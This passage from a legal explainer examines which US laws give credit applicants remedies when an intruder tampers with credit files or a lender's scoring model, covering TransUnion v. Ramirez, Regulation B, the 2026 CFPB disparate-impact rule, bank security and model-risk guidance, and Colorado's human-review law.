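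Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that those 1,853 could sue over TransUnion's procedures but the other 6,332 could not.

The Court separated them because federal courts can hear a claim for damages only from someone who has suffered concrete harm. A false report that reaches a lender damages a person's reputation, much as a defamatory statement does. The majority compared an alert that never left TransUnion's files to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. The 6,332 also argued that they were at risk of future harm, but they hadn't shown that the alerts ever reached anyone or led to a refusal of credit, according to a passage quoted in BCLP's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

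The vote was 5 to 4. An appeals court had set punitive damages at $3,936.88 per person, so excluding the 6,332 removed about $25 million in punitive damages from the case. All 8,185 had also complained about the format of letters from TransUnion, but only Ramirez could sue over that (Orrick, 2021).

Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* points out a weakness in the figure of 6,332, which came from an agreement between the two sides that covered only about six months. The Court accepted that TransUnion might have sent out some of those people's reports at other times.

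Ana is in the same position as the 1,853, because her lender received the false entry and refused her. But suppose an intruder adds a missed payment to 10,000 files, and lenders request 300 of them before the bureau restores the files a week later. Only those 300 people could seek damages in federal court. The other 9,700 could still dispute the entries, and some state courts might hear their claims.

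### Dina's letter can be true and still useless

Dina also gets a free copy of her credit report, but she finds nothing wrong with it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits discrimination in lending, entitles her to specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must either give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

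Dina's letter says she was refused because her balances are too high compared with her credit limits. That reason is accurate, because the tampered model gave her credit use enough weight to put her over the cut-off. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. So the letter doesn't need to mention that the weight is 3, and the lender doesn't know that it should be 2.

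In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that using a complex model doesn't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on guidance. The circulars wouldn't have helped Dina, because the reasons her lender gave her were specific and accurate.

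Dina would have more rights if the attacker had also hidden the real reason for her refusal. Suppose the attacker made the model refuse everyone on her street, and the lender's explanation program gave her credit use as the reason. Her notice would then be false. Regulation B can excuse an inadvertent error if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it, but the lender must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the error. Dina would learn from the corrected notice that the model had refused her because of her address. No court appears to have decided whether a hacked model counts as an inadvertent error.

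If the lender offers Dina a loan at a higher rate instead and she accepts, Regulation B doesn't require the lender to give reasons.

### Does any other law help Dina?

If the reasons were accurate and nobody can show discrimination, Dina has no claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the Act doesn't require a lender's model to work well.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't help Dina either, because the bureau's report was correct and the lender's own estimate isn't a credit report. She would have a better case if the intruder had tampered with the bureau's scoring software instead of the weight on the lender's computer. A judge let a claim of that kind go ahead against Equifax, but the parties settled before a final ruling.

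A refused applicant could sue the lender for negligence, but courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), for example, California's Supreme Court held that a lender had no general duty of care when it handled a borrower's request to change a mortgage. That borrower at least had a contract with the lender, which a refused applicant does not.

The federal law against computer hacking lets some victims sue the intruder, but it mainly covers the cost of investigating and repairing damaged systems, which the lender bears. The intruder may also be unknown or unable to pay.

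The laws against unfair business practices fit Dina's case best. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. Leaving a scoring model open to tampering could qualify, since applicants have no way to protect themselves. Federal agencies can enforce the federal statutes, but Dina can't sue under them. Some states let consumers sue under similar laws, though the conditions vary. Without a favourable state law, she probably can't get compensation.

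### Attacks on a group, and the new rule on discrimination

Suppose the intruder had instead changed the model to refuse far more women than men. Until July 2026, Regulation B supported disparate impact claims, which challenge an apparently neutral rule that harms one group much more than others without sufficient business justification. Such claims suit cases where a model was attacked, because they don't require proof that the lender meant to discriminate.

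The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator responsible for Regulation B had interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as not allowing disparate impact claims. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

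The rule also makes it harder to claim that a lender discouraged people from applying, and it restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The agency's summary, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Final Rule* (2026), lists only these three subjects, so the duty to give reasons hasn't changed.

PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* (2026) reports that the industry had backed the proposal. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) suggests that the rule could reduce banks' compliance and litigation risk. It also notes the CFPB's argument that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact. Consumer lawyers argue in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule severely weakens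 the agency's fair-lending enforcement.

Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. Mortgage applicants may also have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it does cover disparate impact.

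The rule could also make attacks harder to detect, because lenders now have less legal reason to compare approval rates between groups.

### Who hears about altered data

Lenders also have security duties. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers credit bureaus and non-bank lenders such as mortgage companies and car finance firms. It requires them to control access to customer information, manage changes to their systems, and monitor for unauthorised use or tampering. Banks follow separate information-security guidelines, which require them to assess threats of alteration as well as theft. The guidelines also call for banks to consider separation of duties, which would have hindered the TRW clerk.

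New York's cybersecurity rules fit Dina's case better. They cover firms supervised by the state's Department of Financial Services and protect computer systems as well as personal data. Tampering with a model therefore counts as a cybersecurity event even if the intruder never accesses a customer's record.

| Rule | Applies to | Who hears about an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Non-bank lenders and credit bureaus | The FTC, if someone may have obtained unencrypted data on 500 or more people |
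| Bank information-security guidelines | Banks | Customers, if an intruder reached sensitive data and misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible |
| Federal incident rule | Banks | The bank's regulator within 36 hours, if the disruption is serious |
| Model-risk guidance | Mainly large banks | Nobody |
| New York cybersecurity rules | Firms supervised by the state's financial regulator | The regulator within 72 hours, if the incident is serious enough |
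| New York breach law | Businesses that hold New Yorkers' private data | Those people, if unauthorised access compromises the integrity of data such as social security numbers |

None of these rules requires notice to customers merely because someone altered data. The bank guidelines and New York's breach law can still require notice after an alteration, because an intruder usually has to open a record to change it. Ana might therefore get a notice from her bureau if she lives in New York, but Dina wouldn't get one if the intruder changed only a number in a model file. The bank guidelines also protect "customers", which strictly speaking doesn't include someone whose only contact with the bank was a refused application.

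### Looser guidance for bank models

Until April 2026, the guidance for banks addressed the kind of tampering that Dina's lender suffered. OCC (2011), issued jointly with the Federal Reserve, called for banks to let only approved people alter a model's code, log all changes, and review each model at least once a year.

On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which omits the passage on altering code. The new guidance still covers credit-scoring models built with machine learning and recommends monitoring and checks on models bought from outside. But it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

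The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If that means consequences for the bank, refusing Dina counts only as a little lost interest income. The guidance also excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them, so an intruder who lowered the cut-off might not have changed a "model". The security guidelines should still cover such a change, because the software handles customers' data.

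The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also said that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

The agencies argue that practices should vary with a bank's size and risks. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) adds that the old guidance covered the danger of using bad models, while the new guidance also covers the danger of not using models. That is a fair point when a better model would approve more good borrowers. But restricting who can change a model's code costs little and doesn't stop a bank from using the model.

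CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were still asking banks how they use AI in lending and whether they can switch it off. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and AI agents, which the April guidance excludes. The framework would be relevant to a language model that reads payslips, but National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that it creates no new requirements.

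The agencies also want to loosen their guidance on outside suppliers, which matters for models built by contractors. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), the agencies believe some banks applied the 2023 version too strictly to every supplier, whatever the risk. Comments closed on 16 November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren objects to other recent policies that limit examiners' powers, saying they leave banks more vulnerable to cyberattacks.

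### Colorado's right to a human review

Dina's best hope is a Colorado law that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaced a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* welcomed the earlier law's rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal, but warned that they would need aggressive enforcement. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

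The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending decisions that automated technology materially influences. A lender that refuses an applicant, or offers her much worse terms, must explain within 30 days what part the technology played. The applicant can then ask for the model's name and version number and the sources of the data about her. She can have false personal data corrected, but not scores or predictions, so Dina couldn't have her 10.9% changed.

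She could, however, ask for a human review. The reviewer must be able to overrule the decision and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the model. As in the EU, this review could get her approved even if nobody has discovered the attack.

The lender has to offer a review only if it is "commercially reasonable". *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, under the rules Colorado adopted on 19 November, this depends partly on the cost and the possible harm to the applicant. It adds that a company must support a refusal with specific evidence. A lender might therefore refuse to review an application for a small credit card. The law also lets a lender withhold information that would compromise its required cybersecurity programme, and a lender could use this exception as a reason not to mention an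 attack.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and a court order currently prevents this. The AI company xAI challenged the original law, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) adds that the order also protects companies from enforcement over violations that occur before then. If the ruling is delayed, a lender that ignores Dina's request in January may never face a penalty for it.

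In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should get more time, at least a year after the final rules are published. Crenshaw also objected that the state hadn't calculated the cost of compliance, and that its promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" wasn't binding.

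At a hearing in October, financial firms complained that Colorado's notices could duplicate or conflict with the federal ones, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). The state's law partly addresses this by accepting a federal notice that also contains what Colorado requires. The firms also wanted an exemption for credit reports, while consumer advocates warned against changes that would make it harder for people to understand a refusal or correct the data behind it. Federal law already lets Ana correct her credit report, but it gives Dina no right to have a person reconsider her application.

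California's rules on automated decisions, which cover financial services, also apply to existing systems from 1 January 2027. They apply only to technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgment. The state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, so the rules probably won't cover most loan applications.
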